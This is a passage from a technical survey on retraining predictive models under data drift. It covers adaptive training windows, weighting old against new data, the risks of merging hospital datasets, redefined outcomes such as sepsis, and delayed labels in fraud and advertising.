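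3. If that difference is at most 4S(r, δ), double the window and repeat. S is an allowance for statistical error, which shrinks roughly as 1/√r, and δ is the accepted probability of failure.
4. If the difference is larger, stop and train on the latest r examples.

Step 3 works because doubling the window reduces the statistical error by a known amount, while the drift error can rise by no more than the difference between the two windows. If that difference is small, the longer window is at least as good. A large difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so something probably changed within the latest 2r examples, and every longer window would include that change.

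For classifiers, step 2 means training one more model on the latest 2r examples, with the labels of the newer half reversed. If this model does well, it is right about the original labels in the older half and wrong about those in the newer half, so the relation between inputs and outcome has changed.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's error is within a constant factor of the best trade-off achievable with any window, apart from a very small extra term. If the data has not drifted, the algorithm uses at least half of the history and loses almost no accuracy. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that no classification algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

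The constant is a serious limitation. In the bed example, if S is one standard error, which is smaller than the theorem requires, the limit for the first comparison is four standard errors of the eight-month average, or 1.3 points. The eight-month and sixteen-month averages differ by about 0.8 points, so the algorithm goes on to sixteen months. The sixteen-month and thirty-two-month averages differ by 1.6 points, which exceeds the limit of 0.95, so it stops and returns sixteen months. That window has a typical error of 1.5 points, nearly three times that of the best window and worse than using the latest month alone. A hospital could lower the threshold, but then the proof would no longer apply.

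Another practical limit is that the comparison in step 2 is computationally hard for many types of model, although an approximation will do. The algorithm also uses a worst-case estimate of statistical error. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) presents an algorithm that estimates this error from the data, for the simpler task of learning how often each of a set of items occurs. The new algorithm can also handle new items, as when an online shop changes its stock, whereas the earlier one needed a fixed list.

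*A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) similarly proposes testing for a harmful shift between the latest data and the earlier data, and pooling them if the test finds none. Like the doubling rule, this method treats older data as usable until there is evidence against them, rather than assuming that newer data are better.

### Giving old data less weight

A window keeps or discards each record, but one can also keep the old records and count them less. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) study this for a large "source" dataset and a small "target" dataset. For retraining, the source is the old data and the target is the new data. They train a model to minimise the α-weighted error:

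α × (error on new data) + (1 − α) × (error on old data)

Setting α = 1 uses only new data, and α = 0 uses only old data. Training on the two datasets pooled together is equivalent to setting α to the new data's share of all records.

They then prove a bound on how much worse the resulting model can be, on new data, than the best model of its type. Without constants and logarithms, it is

2√d × √(α²/m_new + (1 − α)²/m_old) + 2(1 − α)A.

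Here d is the VC dimension, and m_new and m_old are the numbers of records. The first term is the statistical error, which is smallest when every record counts equally. The second is the error added by using old data, which is proportional to the weight given to that data and to the divergence A.

The divergence has two main components. The first measures how easily models of the chosen type can tell old inputs from new ones. The second is the combined error, on old and new data, of the single model that does best on both. The second matters for concept drift because it is the only one that is large when inputs look the same as before but now lead to different outcomes.

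If all the weight is on the new data, moving a small amount w to the old data lowers the bound's first term by about 2w√(d/m_new) and raises the second by 2wA. This reduces the bound only if √(d/m_new) is greater than A, which means that m_new is less than d/A². Above that threshold, the bound is lowest with no old data, however many old records there are.

For a linear classifier with ten inputs (d = 11) and a divergence of 0.1, the threshold is 11 / 0.01 = 1,100 new examples. Below it, the best weight is

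α = m_new/(m_new + m_old) × [1 + m_old/√(D²(m_new + m_old) − m_new × m_old)],

where D² is the threshold. With 5,000 old records, this gives:

| New records | Share of all records | Best weight on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 6% |
| 500 | 9% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 83% |
| 1,100 or more | 18% or more | 100% |

With 500 new records, each new record counts about five times as much as an old one. Pooled training would give old and new records equal weight, and training on the newest data alone would ignore 5,000 old records that still help.

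These numbers show the general shape of the trade-off but are not an exact rule. A bound limits the worst-case error, and the actual error is usually far lower. With 1,100 new examples and a 5% chance that the bound fails, the theorem with its constants included guarantees only that the error rate is at most 1.6 above the best possible, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. Including the constants also raises the threshold in this example from 1,100 new examples to more than 100,000.

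There is a sharp threshold only because of the form of the bound. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 new patients and an unlimited number of old ones, among whom the share needing a bed was 2 percentage points lower. The mean squared error is 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ with new data alone and 40 × 10⁻⁵ with old data alone. The best mixture puts 18% of the weight on the old data and reduces the error to 7.3 × 10⁻⁵. With 10,000 new patients, the best weight on the old data falls to about 2% and the gain almost disappears, but neither ever reaches zero. In the exact calculation, squared bias grows with the square of the weight on old data, so a small weight adds very little error, whereas the bound's penalty grows in direct proportion to the weight.

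The shape of the bound seems to be right. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of clothing, using some clothing reviews and many reviews of other products. The bound's value was useless as an estimate of the error, because for books and DVDs the divergence alone exceeded the error rate of random guessing. But the measured error followed the same bowl-shaped curve as α changed, and it was low at the α that minimised the bound. With more clothing reviews, the best α rose.

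Measuring A is difficult too. Estimating how much the inputs differ requires no known outcomes, but estimating the other component, the combined error of the best joint model, takes many new cases with known outcomes. Someone who had those would have little need for the old data. For the reviews, Ben-David and colleagues assumed that this component was negligible, which is reasonable for words like "excellent" but much less so for a hospital that has just changed its treatments.

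A single weight for all the old data can also help with some cases and harm others. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (Chen and Feng, 2026) describes training on a mixture as a vote between the datasets for each kind of case. Suppose that for some kind of patient the new data favour "yes" with a strength of 0.2 and the old data favour "no" with a strength of 0.3. If the old data have weight u and the new data have weight 1 − u, the result is 0.2(1 − u) − 0.3u = 0.2 − 0.5u, so the answer changes to "no" once u exceeds 0.4. For other patients the answer changes at a different weight, or not at all. The paper's procedure uses a separate set of new data to check whether the old data helped, and uses a model trained only on new data if they didn't. In the setting it studies, this procedure does only slightly worse than training on the new data alone when the old data are useless.

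### How much old data are worth

In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) define the equivalent size of an old dataset as the number of current examples it could replace. To find it, they train a model on the old data, measure its error on current data, and work out how many current examples would have produced the same error.

Their main theoretical result is that an unlimited amount of old data can be worth only a finite amount of current data. As old examples accumulate, a model learns the old distribution more and more accurately, but the difference between that distribution and the current one still causes error. A model trained on enough current data will have a smaller error.

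In the bed example, records that are ten months old come from a time when the share was 2 percentage points lower. Even an unlimited number of them would leave a squared error of 0.02² = 40 × 10⁻⁵, the same as 0.09 / 0.0004 = 225 current patients would give. If the variance was the same then as now, 100 old records are worth 69 current ones, 1,000 are worth 184 and 10,000 are worth 220, so smaller sets lose a smaller share of their value. Valavi and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that companies should retrain more often as they collect data faster.

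Chen and Feng find a similar ceiling for a class of classification problems. Up to constants, m old examples are worth m s²/(1 + mτ²) new ones, where s is the strength of the signal that carries over and τ is how far the boundary between the two outcomes may have tilted. As m grows, this value levels off at s²/τ², because even an exact estimate of the old boundary doesn't show how far it has tilted since.

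To measure the loss of value in practice, Valavi and colleagues used posts and comments from the discussion site Reddit, written between 2006 and 2018. They divided the text by date and trained small versions of the language model GPT-2, with 44.9 million parameters, to predict the next word. For each period they trained models on 1.25 million to 40 million words, which showed how the error fell as the amount of text grew. They then tested every model on the other periods and converted each error into an equivalent amount of text from the test period. After about seven years, 100 MB of text was worth 50 MB of current text. (Their detailed results put it at seven to eight years.)

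That is a slow decline, and the average hides large differences between topics. In a companion paper, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021), in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, estimated how long 100 MB of text from individual Reddit forums takes to lose half its value:

| Forum | Half-life in years |
|---|---|
| Hockey | 2.8 |
| World news | 3.0 |
| Politics | 4.6 |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 |
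| Technology | 12.8 |
| Relationships | 66.7 |
| History | 168.9 |

The order is plausible, but the individual figures are rough. A half-life of 169 years, estimated from little more than a decade of posts, only means that the researchers saw almost no decline. The half-lives also assume a smooth decline, but text from the politics forum in 2012 lost most of its value around 2015, as the 2016 US presidential election approached. Someone measuring its value in 2014 would have expected the text to stay useful much longer. Converting errors into amounts of text also magnifies small mistakes. In one example from the paper, a change of 0.1 in the error corresponds to about 5 MB when the equivalent size is near 25 MB, and to about 50 MB when the error is lower.

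Valavi and colleagues also propose a rule for discarding old data. For a dataset collected over a period, they define the equivalent time as the date from which an equally large dataset would give the same error. They then consider deleting everything older than that date. The remaining dataset is smaller but more recent, so its records are worth more on average. If the gain in value per record outweighs the loss of records, they delete the old data and repeat the process with a new equivalent time. For example, deleting 40% of the records helps only if the average value per record rises by a factor of more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

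The rule works well on the hospital's twelve months of data. The average age of the records is 5.5 months, which is also the equivalent time. The 12,000 records are worth only about 700 current ones, less than the latest month alone. Deleting everything older than 5.5 months leaves six months of data, worth 2,250 current records. The next cut, at 2.5 months, leaves three months, worth about 2,650. Another cut would lower the value, so the rule stops there, close to the best window of four months, which is worth about 2,860. The drift is known in this example, but a real hospital would first have to estimate how quickly its data lose value.

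Valavi and colleagues accept that reducing the weight of old records is better in principle than deleting them, but they defend deletion as more practical because the best weights change as the dataset grows, and a company would have to keep re-estimating them on all its data. For the hospital, the difference is small. Weighting the last five months 5:4:3:2:1, newest first, gives a mean squared error of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 3.15 × 10⁻⁵ for the unweighted four-month window.

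## What goes wrong when old and new records are merged

Old and new records often contain different measurements, or measurements taken in different ways, but the calculations in the last section assume that old records differ only in describing an earlier time. When a hospital buys new scanners, changes its software or adopts a new definition of a disease, it ends up with two kinds of record. A model trained on both can be worse than one trained on a single kind, even though each kind may be good enough to train a model on.

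Most experiments on this problem merge records from different hospitals rather than different years. They are relevant to retraining because a hospital that replaces its scanners has in effect added a second source of data. But records from two hospitals probably differ more than records from two years at the same hospital, so the experiments may overstate the risk of merging old and new records.

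### Sources as clues

Suppose hospital A has 1,000 chest X-rays, 340 of which show pneumonia, and hospital B has 3,000, 30 of which do. At both hospitals, a shadow on the lung appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others. The two sets of images also differ in a way unrelated to disease, such as the lettering in the corner.

A model trained on hospital A alone learns that the risk of pneumonia is 67% for patients with a shadow (272 of 404) and 11% for those without one (68 of 596). If it predicts pneumonia whenever the risk is above 50%, it flags every patient with a shadow and is correct for 80% of patients in every group. A model trained on both hospitals can also use the lettering. At hospital B, only 24 of the 618 patients with a shadow have pneumonia, so the model learns that their risk is 4% and never flags anyone there.

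| Group | X-rays | Correct, trained on A | Correct, trained on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, pneumonia | 340 | 80% | 80% |
| A, no pneumonia | 660 | 80% | 80% |
| B, pneumonia | 30 | 80% | 0% |
| B, no pneumonia | 2,970 | 80% | 100% |
| All | 4,000 | 80% | 94% |

Merging the data raised overall accuracy from 80% to 94%, and the model no longer finds any of the pneumonia at hospital B.

The merged model's probabilities are correct, since 4% is the risk for a patient at hospital B with a shadow. It also ranks the patients at hospital B as well as before, so lowering the cut-off there would correct the problem. Errors are harder to correct when the link between source and disease changes. If a hospital installs its first new scanner in the emergency department, where pneumonia is common, a retrained model can learn to associate images from that scanner with pneumonia. Once every ward has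 the new scanner, the model will predict far too many cases.

Real image models do pick up such clues. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, merged X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Sorting the X-rays by hospital, without looking at the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861. A neural network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on a mixed test set, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone. Networks trained and tested on a single hospital scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH, so the merged network was hardly better at finding pneumonia at Mount Sinai and slightly worse at NIH. It scored higher on the mixed test set because it could tell the two hospitals apart.

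To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital, fixed the overall share with pneumonia at 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common in both samples, the network performed about as well on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, as on the mixed test set from the two hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common in one sample as in the other, the network scored higher on the mixed test set but not on the Indiana X-rays.

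Even so, merging the full datasets did not visibly hurt performance in Indiana. The network trained on the merged data scored 0.815 there, compared with 0.756 and 0.725 for the two networks each trained on one hospital's data. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the improvement could be due to chance.

### How often a second hospital makes things worse

An average score can hide a failure like the one at hospital B, so *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports worst-group accuracy. This is the lowest accuracy among four groups of test patients, those with and without the disease at each of two hospitals.

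They used four public collections, each with 100,000 to 243,000 chest X-rays, and nine labels, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. For each label, they trained one network on X-rays from a single hospital and another on X-rays from that hospital and a second one, then tested both networks on new patients from both hospitals. Twelve ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels gave 108 comparisons, each repeated with three random seeds. The design favours merging because the test always includes patients from the added hospital.

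Adding data from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). When the researchers cut the merged dataset down to the size of the original one, the share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit in the other cases came from having more images.

The networks seem to have used the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis. In 37 of the 47 failures, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from the hospital alone and fell for the rest. A network trained to identify the hospital from an 8-by-8-pixel square of an image chose correctly among the four hospitals 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when networks were trained only to detect disease, a simple classifier could use their internal features to distinguish hospitals that the networks had never been trained on.

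As in the example, the damage tended to be worst when the disease was rarer in the added hospital than in the original one. Adding a second hospital's data nearly always improved detection of an enlarged heart but seldom improved detection of pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so a network gains more from relying on which hospital an image came from.

Some of these losses may be less serious than they look. Accuracy depends on the cut-off for calling an X-ray diseased, and a different cut-off for each hospital might have recovered part of the loss. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16%, so many of the comparisons are between two networks that both fail badly on some group.

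Compton and colleagues tried balancing the merged data by discarding healthy X-rays from the hospital where the disease is rarer until both hospitals had the same share of cases. Of the 47 merged datasets that had done harm, 45 worked better after balancing, but only 33 then beat training on the single hospital's data. Balancing also worsened results for 26 of the 61 merged datasets that had already helped, probably because it discards so much data. Hospital B in the example would keep only 58 of its 2,970 healthy X-rays.

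Balancing can also fail because it removes only the overall link between hospital and disease. The two can still be linked among patients whose images look alike, so the hospital can remain a useful clue. Weighting the X-rays differently would balance the hospitals without discarding data, but the study did not test this.

### A larger dataset can be less representative

Merging can do harm even if the model doesn't learn to recognise the source. If a hospital has 1,500 records and adds 4,500 from elsewhere, three quarters of its training data describe other hospitals' patients. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) proves, for a broad family of distance measures, that adding a source moves the training data further from the target patients if the source is far enough from them. The larger dataset still reduces statistical error, so the model may end up better or worse.

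They tested this on eICU, a database of American intensive care patients that identifies hospitals only by number. They trained models to predict death from the first 24 hours of data at the 12 largest hospitals, using 1,500 patients from each hospital for training and 400 for testing. Adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUROC of a logistic regression by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

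Trying every combination of hospitals would take too long, so Shen and colleagues looked for a quick way to choose. Their method works like this:

1. Combine the records of the target hospital and a candidate hospital, including the outcomes.
2. Train a logistic regression to predict which of the two hospitals each record came from.
3. Average the probabilities it assigns to the correct hospital. An average near 0.5 means that the two sets of records are hard to tell apart, and an average near 1 means that they are very different.
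4. Add the candidates with the lowest scores first.

At hospital 199, a model trained on the hospital's own data had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. A mixture of data from all the hospitals left it at 0.842.

These figures are averages over 25 runs, but with typical death rates of 5% to 10%, a test set of 400 patients contains only 20 to 40 deaths, so the differences are less certain than three decimal places suggest. Across all pairs of hospitals, the score also correlated only weakly (−0.30) with the change in AUROC from training on one hospital and testing on another, but comparing the hospitals by their patients' age, sex and race did not reliably predict the change. The type of model also matters. At hospital 443, data from even the three least similar hospitals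 slightly improved a recurrent neural network.

### Choosing which sources to add

The similarity score worked better in *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination* (Fuentes, Xu and Chen, 2025), which applied it across the same 12 hospitals. The researchers computed it on encrypted records so that hospitals could compare their data before agreeing to share any. Adding data from the most similar hospital raised AUROC at 10 of the 12 hospitals, and adding data from the two or three most similar raised it at all 12. With three added hospitals, the median gain was 0.020, compared with 0.008 when the researchers matched hospitals by patients' race. The score failed at hospital 243, where no other way of choosing did well either.

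This is good evidence that merging can help when a hospital has only 1,500 records of its own. A hospital with far more data would probably gain less.

A hospital's overall AUROC can also rise while accuracy falls for some of its patients. At hospital 199, the three additions that improved AUROC reduced accuracy for the worst-off group of patients from 75% to 50%, though Shen and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the groups.

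Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, looked more closely at such groups, again in eICU. They started with 1,000 patients, added up to 1,000 more from another hospital, and measured accuracy separately for Black patients, White patients and others. Changes in a group's accuracy tracked the gap between the share of its patients that the model predicted would die and the share that died. When an added hospital narrowed this gap, accuracy usually rose. Neither the similarity score nor the number of patients added from a group predicted whether that group would benefit.

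Part of this relationship follows from arithmetic, because a model must make at least as many errors as the difference between the number of deaths it predicts and the number that occur. If 10% of a group die and the model predicts that 25% will, its accuracy cannot exceed 85%. The gap is also awkward to use for choosing a source, because calculating it means training a model with each candidate and testing it on patients whose outcomes are known, and anyone who has done that can compare the accuracies directly.

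Tan and colleagues recommend choosing the source carefully and then recalibrating, but their results only partly support this. With the worst choice of source, recalibration changed a 3.4% loss of accuracy for White patients into a 1.2% gain. But it increased the worst loss from 4.1% to 5.9% for Black patients, and from 3.4% to 13.0% for patients of other races. They fitted the recalibration on only 200 patients, which may be too few to correct the predictions for small groups.

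Another option is to keep the datasets separate and merge the predictions. *Learning predictive models for combinations of heterogeneous proteomic data sources* (2026) describes two sets of protein measurements for which a classifier trained on the merged data could do worse than one trained on either set alone. Training a model on each set and combining the models worked better. According to the paper, this result from a single pair of datasets is hard to generalise.

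### Fields that appear and vanish

The American cancer registry that Zhou and colleagues used in their backtests has records from 1975 to 2013, and it changed how it describes tumours during that time. It introduced a four-digit code for the extent of the disease in 1983, replaced it with a ten-digit code by 1988, and dropped that code in 2003. As a result, the ten-digit fields are blank for 56% of the lung cancer patients, and the four-digit field for lymph nodes is blank for 88%.

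The AUROC of models predicting five-year survival from lung cancer jumped when the four-digit code was introduced in 1983 and again when the ten-digit code was introduced in 1988. But models trained while the four-digit code was in use later lost much of their accuracy, and in 2003 so did models trained only on recent years.

Models trained on the full history since 1975 avoided the drop in 2003. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to predict survival without the ten-digit fields, because those fields were blank for patients from before 1988. A model trained only on patients from, say, 1995 to 1998 had no such examples to learn from. The number of records can't be the reason, because a sample of the full history no larger than the recent window also avoided the drop.

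In this case, merging records with different fields made the model more robust. The old records helped because they lacked information that later became unavailable again. Someone without such records can still check for the danger by blanking out a recently added field in the test data and measuring how far the AUROC falls.

A change of software can have the same effect as a change of codes. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of the intensive care database MIMIC by Nestor and colleagues, who found that the AUROC of models predicting death fell suddenly when the hospital replaced its record system in 2008. Nestor and colleagues overcame the drop by training on the full history and grouping fields from both systems by clinical concept, so that two differently named fields for heart rate, for example, would count as one.

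### When the outcome is redefined

The definition of the outcome a model predicts can also change. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is especially prone to this because doctors diagnose it using agreed criteria. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* notes that no test can confirm it. The 1991 criteria required a presumed infection and at least two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a fast pulse, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. *Data-driven discovery of a novel sepsis pre-shock state predicts impending septic shock* cites an estimate that up to 90% of intensive care patients have these signs at some point.

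In 2016, new international criteria called Sepsis-3 defined sepsis by organ failure instead of the old signs. According to *Early Detection of Sepsis With Machine Learning Techniques*, a patient must now have a suspected or proven infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which measures how badly the organs are working. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that models trained on the old definition perform erratically when tested on the new one.

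Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients a year who have an infection, a fever and a fast pulse but no organ failure. All of them have sepsis under the old definition, and none do under the new one. If the hospital trains a model on one year of records from before the change and one from after it, the model learns that such patients have a 50% risk of sepsis, which is wrong under both definitions. With five old years and one new year, the learned risk is 83%. Retraining every year on all available records would correct the error only slowly, and a backtest that used the recorded outcomes would score predictions for the older years against the old definition.

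The choice of definition can have a large effect on a model's score. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested one model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, using three definitions that are all in current use:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
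| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The patients and the predictions were identical in all three rows. A hospital that switched from SEP-1 to the Adult Sepsis Event definition would see its AUROC fall by 0.09, and might retrain the model even though its predictions had not changed. Training on one definition and testing on another doesn't always lower the score. This model was trained on Sepsis-3 outcomes but scored highest on SEP-1, which still uses the old signs along with organ failure.

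Researchers can interpret even a single definition differently. Sepsis-3 doesn't specify when sepsis begins, so some researchers use the time of organ failure, some use the time when doctors first suspected an infection, and others use whichever came first. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, compared these interpretations on MIMIC. They found between 867 and 2,178 cases of sepsis, depending on the interpretation and related settings. The choice of interpretation changed AUROC by up to 6%, while the choice among three types of model changed it by 1% to 5%. Much of the difference between interpretations arose because each excluded different patients, and it shrank when the researchers excluded the same patients every time.

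These studies train each model on a single definition, so they don't show how much mixing definitions harms performance in practice. The obvious remedy is to apply the new definition to the old records, which is possible if the hospital has kept the underlying measurements. Dutta and colleagues did much the same when they used database queries to apply three definitions to one set of patients.

Old records may lack the data needed to label patients correctly. Cohen and colleagues identified suspected infections from blood cultures and antibiotics, but the MIMIC database has few records of antibiotics from before 2004. A patient treated for sepsis before then could therefore be labeled as not having it. Because the database does not give the year of each admission, the researchers could not remove only the affected patients, so they discarded every record from the hospital's older software,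 used until 2008.

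## Outcomes that are known only later

In the sepsis study, the oldest records were useless because they lacked the treatment data that show who had sepsis. The newest records in a dataset can be just as useless because the outcome hasn't happened yet or nobody has noticed it. For example, a shop that retrains its advertising model tonight has all of yesterday's clicks, but it doesn't have the purchases that some of those people will make next week.

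Label delay is the time between an event and the moment anyone knows its true outcome. It can range from hours to years. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that a working card-fraud system had blocked only 1% of the affected cards one hour after the first fraud on a card, and 30% after a day. Most of the blocks came within a week to ten days. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a much longer delay for fraud, 30 to 180 days, perhaps because it counts the time disputes take. For consumer credit, it gives 12 to 36 months. A lender that retrains at the end of 2026 on three-year loans has complete outcomes only for loans it made before 2024.

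The two simple ways to handle delayed outcomes both harm the model. Waiting for the outcomes makes the model stale. Training right away means recording a "no", called an immature label, for every outcome that hasn't happened yet, and some of those will turn into a "yes".

### A stale model or a wrong one

Suppose 10% of clicks on an advertisement lead to a purchase. Half of the purchases come within a day, 80% within a week and all within a month. A model trained on day-old clicks, with purchases still to come counted as "no", learns a purchase rate of 5%.

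Now suppose the true rate has fallen to 9%. A model trained on month-old clicks, with complete outcomes, still predicts 10% and is wrong by 1 point. The model trained on day-old clicks predicts half the true rate, 4.5%, and is wrong by 4.5 points. Even a model trained on week-old clicks predicts 7.2% and is wrong by 1.8 points. The true rate would have to fall below 8.3% for the week-old model to be more accurate than the month-old one, and below 6.7% for the day-old model to be.

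If every kind of click had the same delays, only the calibration would be wrong, and doubling the day-old model's predictions would correct it. But Gu, Sheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Real Negatives Matter* that people take longer to buy expensive products. Suppose half of the clicks are on cheap products, with a purchase rate of 8%, and half are on expensive ones, with a rate of 12%. If 80% of the cheap purchases but only 30% of the expensive ones happen within a day, the model learns rates of 6.4% for cheap products and 3.6% for expensive ones. The predicted total is still half of what it should be, but the model also wrongly ranks cheap products above expensive ones.

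A recorded "yes" can also become a "no" later. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) deals with one such case, purchases that customers return for a refund.

The delay also distorts any score computed on the cases with known outcomes. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes a score that is only out of date, because the delay is unrelated to the outcome or the model, from one that is biased, because the delay depends on the outcome. Scores in advertising are biased in this way, since a purchase can be known within a minute, while the lack of one is certain only once the time for buying has run out.

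Many fields wait a fixed period for outcomes to become known. Finding a software defect can take from a day to more than 11 years, and *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites 90 days as a reasonable compromise between getting correct labels and avoiding drift. Verdicts on whether a file is malware can take weeks or months to settle, so *SEED* (2026) holds new files back for 1, 3 or 11 months before using them for retraining. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), payment companies commonly observe transactions for 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model.

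### What waiting costs

Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, measured the cost of waiting in a setting where the labels arrive late but are always right. They fed a neural network a stream of images in order of time. Each step went like this:

1. A batch of new images arrives without labels, and the network classifies them.
2. The labels arrive for the batch from d steps earlier.
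3. The network trains on labelled images, within a fixed budget of computation.

The network is scored on its accuracy on the new images. On CLOC, a set of 39 million images used to train models to recognize where a picture was taken, accuracy was 20.2% with no delay. It fell to about 15.8% with a delay of 10 steps, 12.8% with 50 and 11.7% with 100. More than half of the drop came within the first 10 steps.

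Ten steps on CLOC cover only 1,280 images, and the world can't change much in that time. A likely explanation, which Csaba and colleagues mention, is that images of the same category arrive in bursts. A network with up-to-date labels can then score well by repeating the labels it has just learned, and even a short delay removes that shortcut. A hospital whose patients don't arrive in such bursts would probably lose much less from a short delay.

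The loss on yearbook portraits like those Holzinger and Colletti used looks more like the effect of real drift. It was 5 points with a delay of 10 steps, 20.5 with a delay of 50, and 34 with a delay of 100, about a third of the stream. When men's appearance changed in the 1970s, the network without a delay lost a little accuracy and soon recovered, while networks with delays of 10 or 50 steps lost more and recovered later.

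Csaba and colleagues tested 12 methods of learning from the newest images before their labels arrive. Some learn general features from the unlabelled images, some train the network on its own predictions, and some adjust the network just before it classifies the next batch. With the same amount of computation, none of them beat training only on the older images, whose labels had arrived, except for gains of at most 2.3 points on the yearbook portraits. The main reason seems to be that learning from unlabelled images used up computation that helped more when it went to extra training on the older, labelled ones.

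Csaba and colleagues then proposed a cheaper method, which uses the new images only to choose which old ones to train on:

1. The network guesses a label for each new image.
2. From a store of old labelled images, the method picks out those whose true label matches the guess.
3. It measures how closely each of these resembles the new image, using the features that the network computes.
4. It draws training images at random, giving similar ones a higher chance, and the network trains on them in place of the newest labelled batch.

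On a dataset of landmarks, the method recovered all of the lost performance at a delay of 10 steps and 87% of it at 100. At the same delays, it recovered 33% and 16% on CLOC, and almost nothing on the yearbook portraits, presumably because old portraits don't resemble those showing new fashions. The method also can't help with concept drift, because it assumes that an old image and a similar new one have the same label.

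In a more surprising side experiment on the landmarks, replacing the newest labelled batch with a random draw from the store also improved accuracy considerably. When labels arrived late, the newest labelled images were worse for training than a random sample of older ones, because the network fitted too closely to a period that had already passed.

### What not waiting costs

Advertisers have a strong reason not to wait before updating a model. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) reports that even a five-minute delay could be very damaging at Twitter, because new campaigns keep starting and the mix of advertisements changes by the hour.

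Gu and colleagues tested what happens when a company updates its model with immature labels. They used click records from the advertising company Criteo and from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. They trained a model on the first part of each dataset, then replayed the rest hour by hour, training on one hour of clicks and testing on the next. For the updated models, they waited 15 minutes for a purchase before labelling a click. The table compares these models with the original model left frozen, and with a model that received the true outcomes immediately, which is impossible in practice. Log loss penalises probabilities far from what happened, so it reflects calibration as well as ranking, and lower is better.

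| Model | Criteo AUROC | Criteo log loss | Taobao AUROC | Taobao log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.8075 | 0.5425 | 0.6087 | 0.7693 |
| Updated, 15-minute labels | 0.7989 | 0.6149 | 0.6395 | 0.7754 |
| Updated, late purchases added | 0.8348 | 0.4079 | 0.6427 | 0.6756 |
| Updated, full correction | 0.8394 | 0.3943 | 0.6483 | 0.6550 |
| Updated, true outcomes | 0.8429 | 0.3891 | 0.6537 | 0.6436 |

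On Criteo, the model updated every hour with uncorrected labels did worse than the old one on both measures, even though the old model also had some immature labels. Gu and colleagues had counted a purchase as "no" if it came after the first part of the data ended. On Taobao, the same kind of updating improved the ranking but made log loss slightly worse. The difference probably comes from the delays, since about 55% of Taobao purchases came within 15 minutes, compared with 35% on Criteo.

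Fresh data helped in both cases, but on Criteo they helped only after Gu and colleagues corrected the labels. They did this mostly by giving the model the same click again, now labeled "yes", when a purchase came in late.

### Correcting for purchases still to come

A click with no purchase yet is weak evidence at first that none will follow, but the evidence becomes stronger with time. In the earlier example, 950 of every 1,000 clicks have no purchase after a day, and 50 of those (5.3%) eventually lead to one. After a week, 920 have no purchase, and 20 of those (2.2%) eventually lead to one. In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad (2026) works out how much information the absence of an outcome so far provides, and proves that, when the total time for collecting data is fixed, waiting a moderate time can give better results than using labels immediately.

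Olivier Chapelle built a correction on this idea in 2014. As Ktena and colleagues describe it, his method trains two models together. One predicts the probability p that a click ever leads to a purchase, and the other predicts how fast the purchase comes, as a rate λ. The probability that a click of age a has no purchase yet is then

(1 − p) + p × exp(−λa).

The first part covers people who will never buy, and the second covers people who will but haven't yet. For a click that is one minute old, the sum is close to 1 whatever p is, so a missing purchase barely affects the estimate of p. After a long time, the second part approaches zero and a missing purchase counts fully as a negative example. After training, only the model for p stays in use.

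The formula's weakness is that it assumes purchases arrive at a constant rate. If half of the purchases come within a day, the formula implies that more than 99% come within a week, but in the example only 80% did. Later methods were therefore designed to estimate the delays without assuming a particular distribution, or to avoid modelling them.

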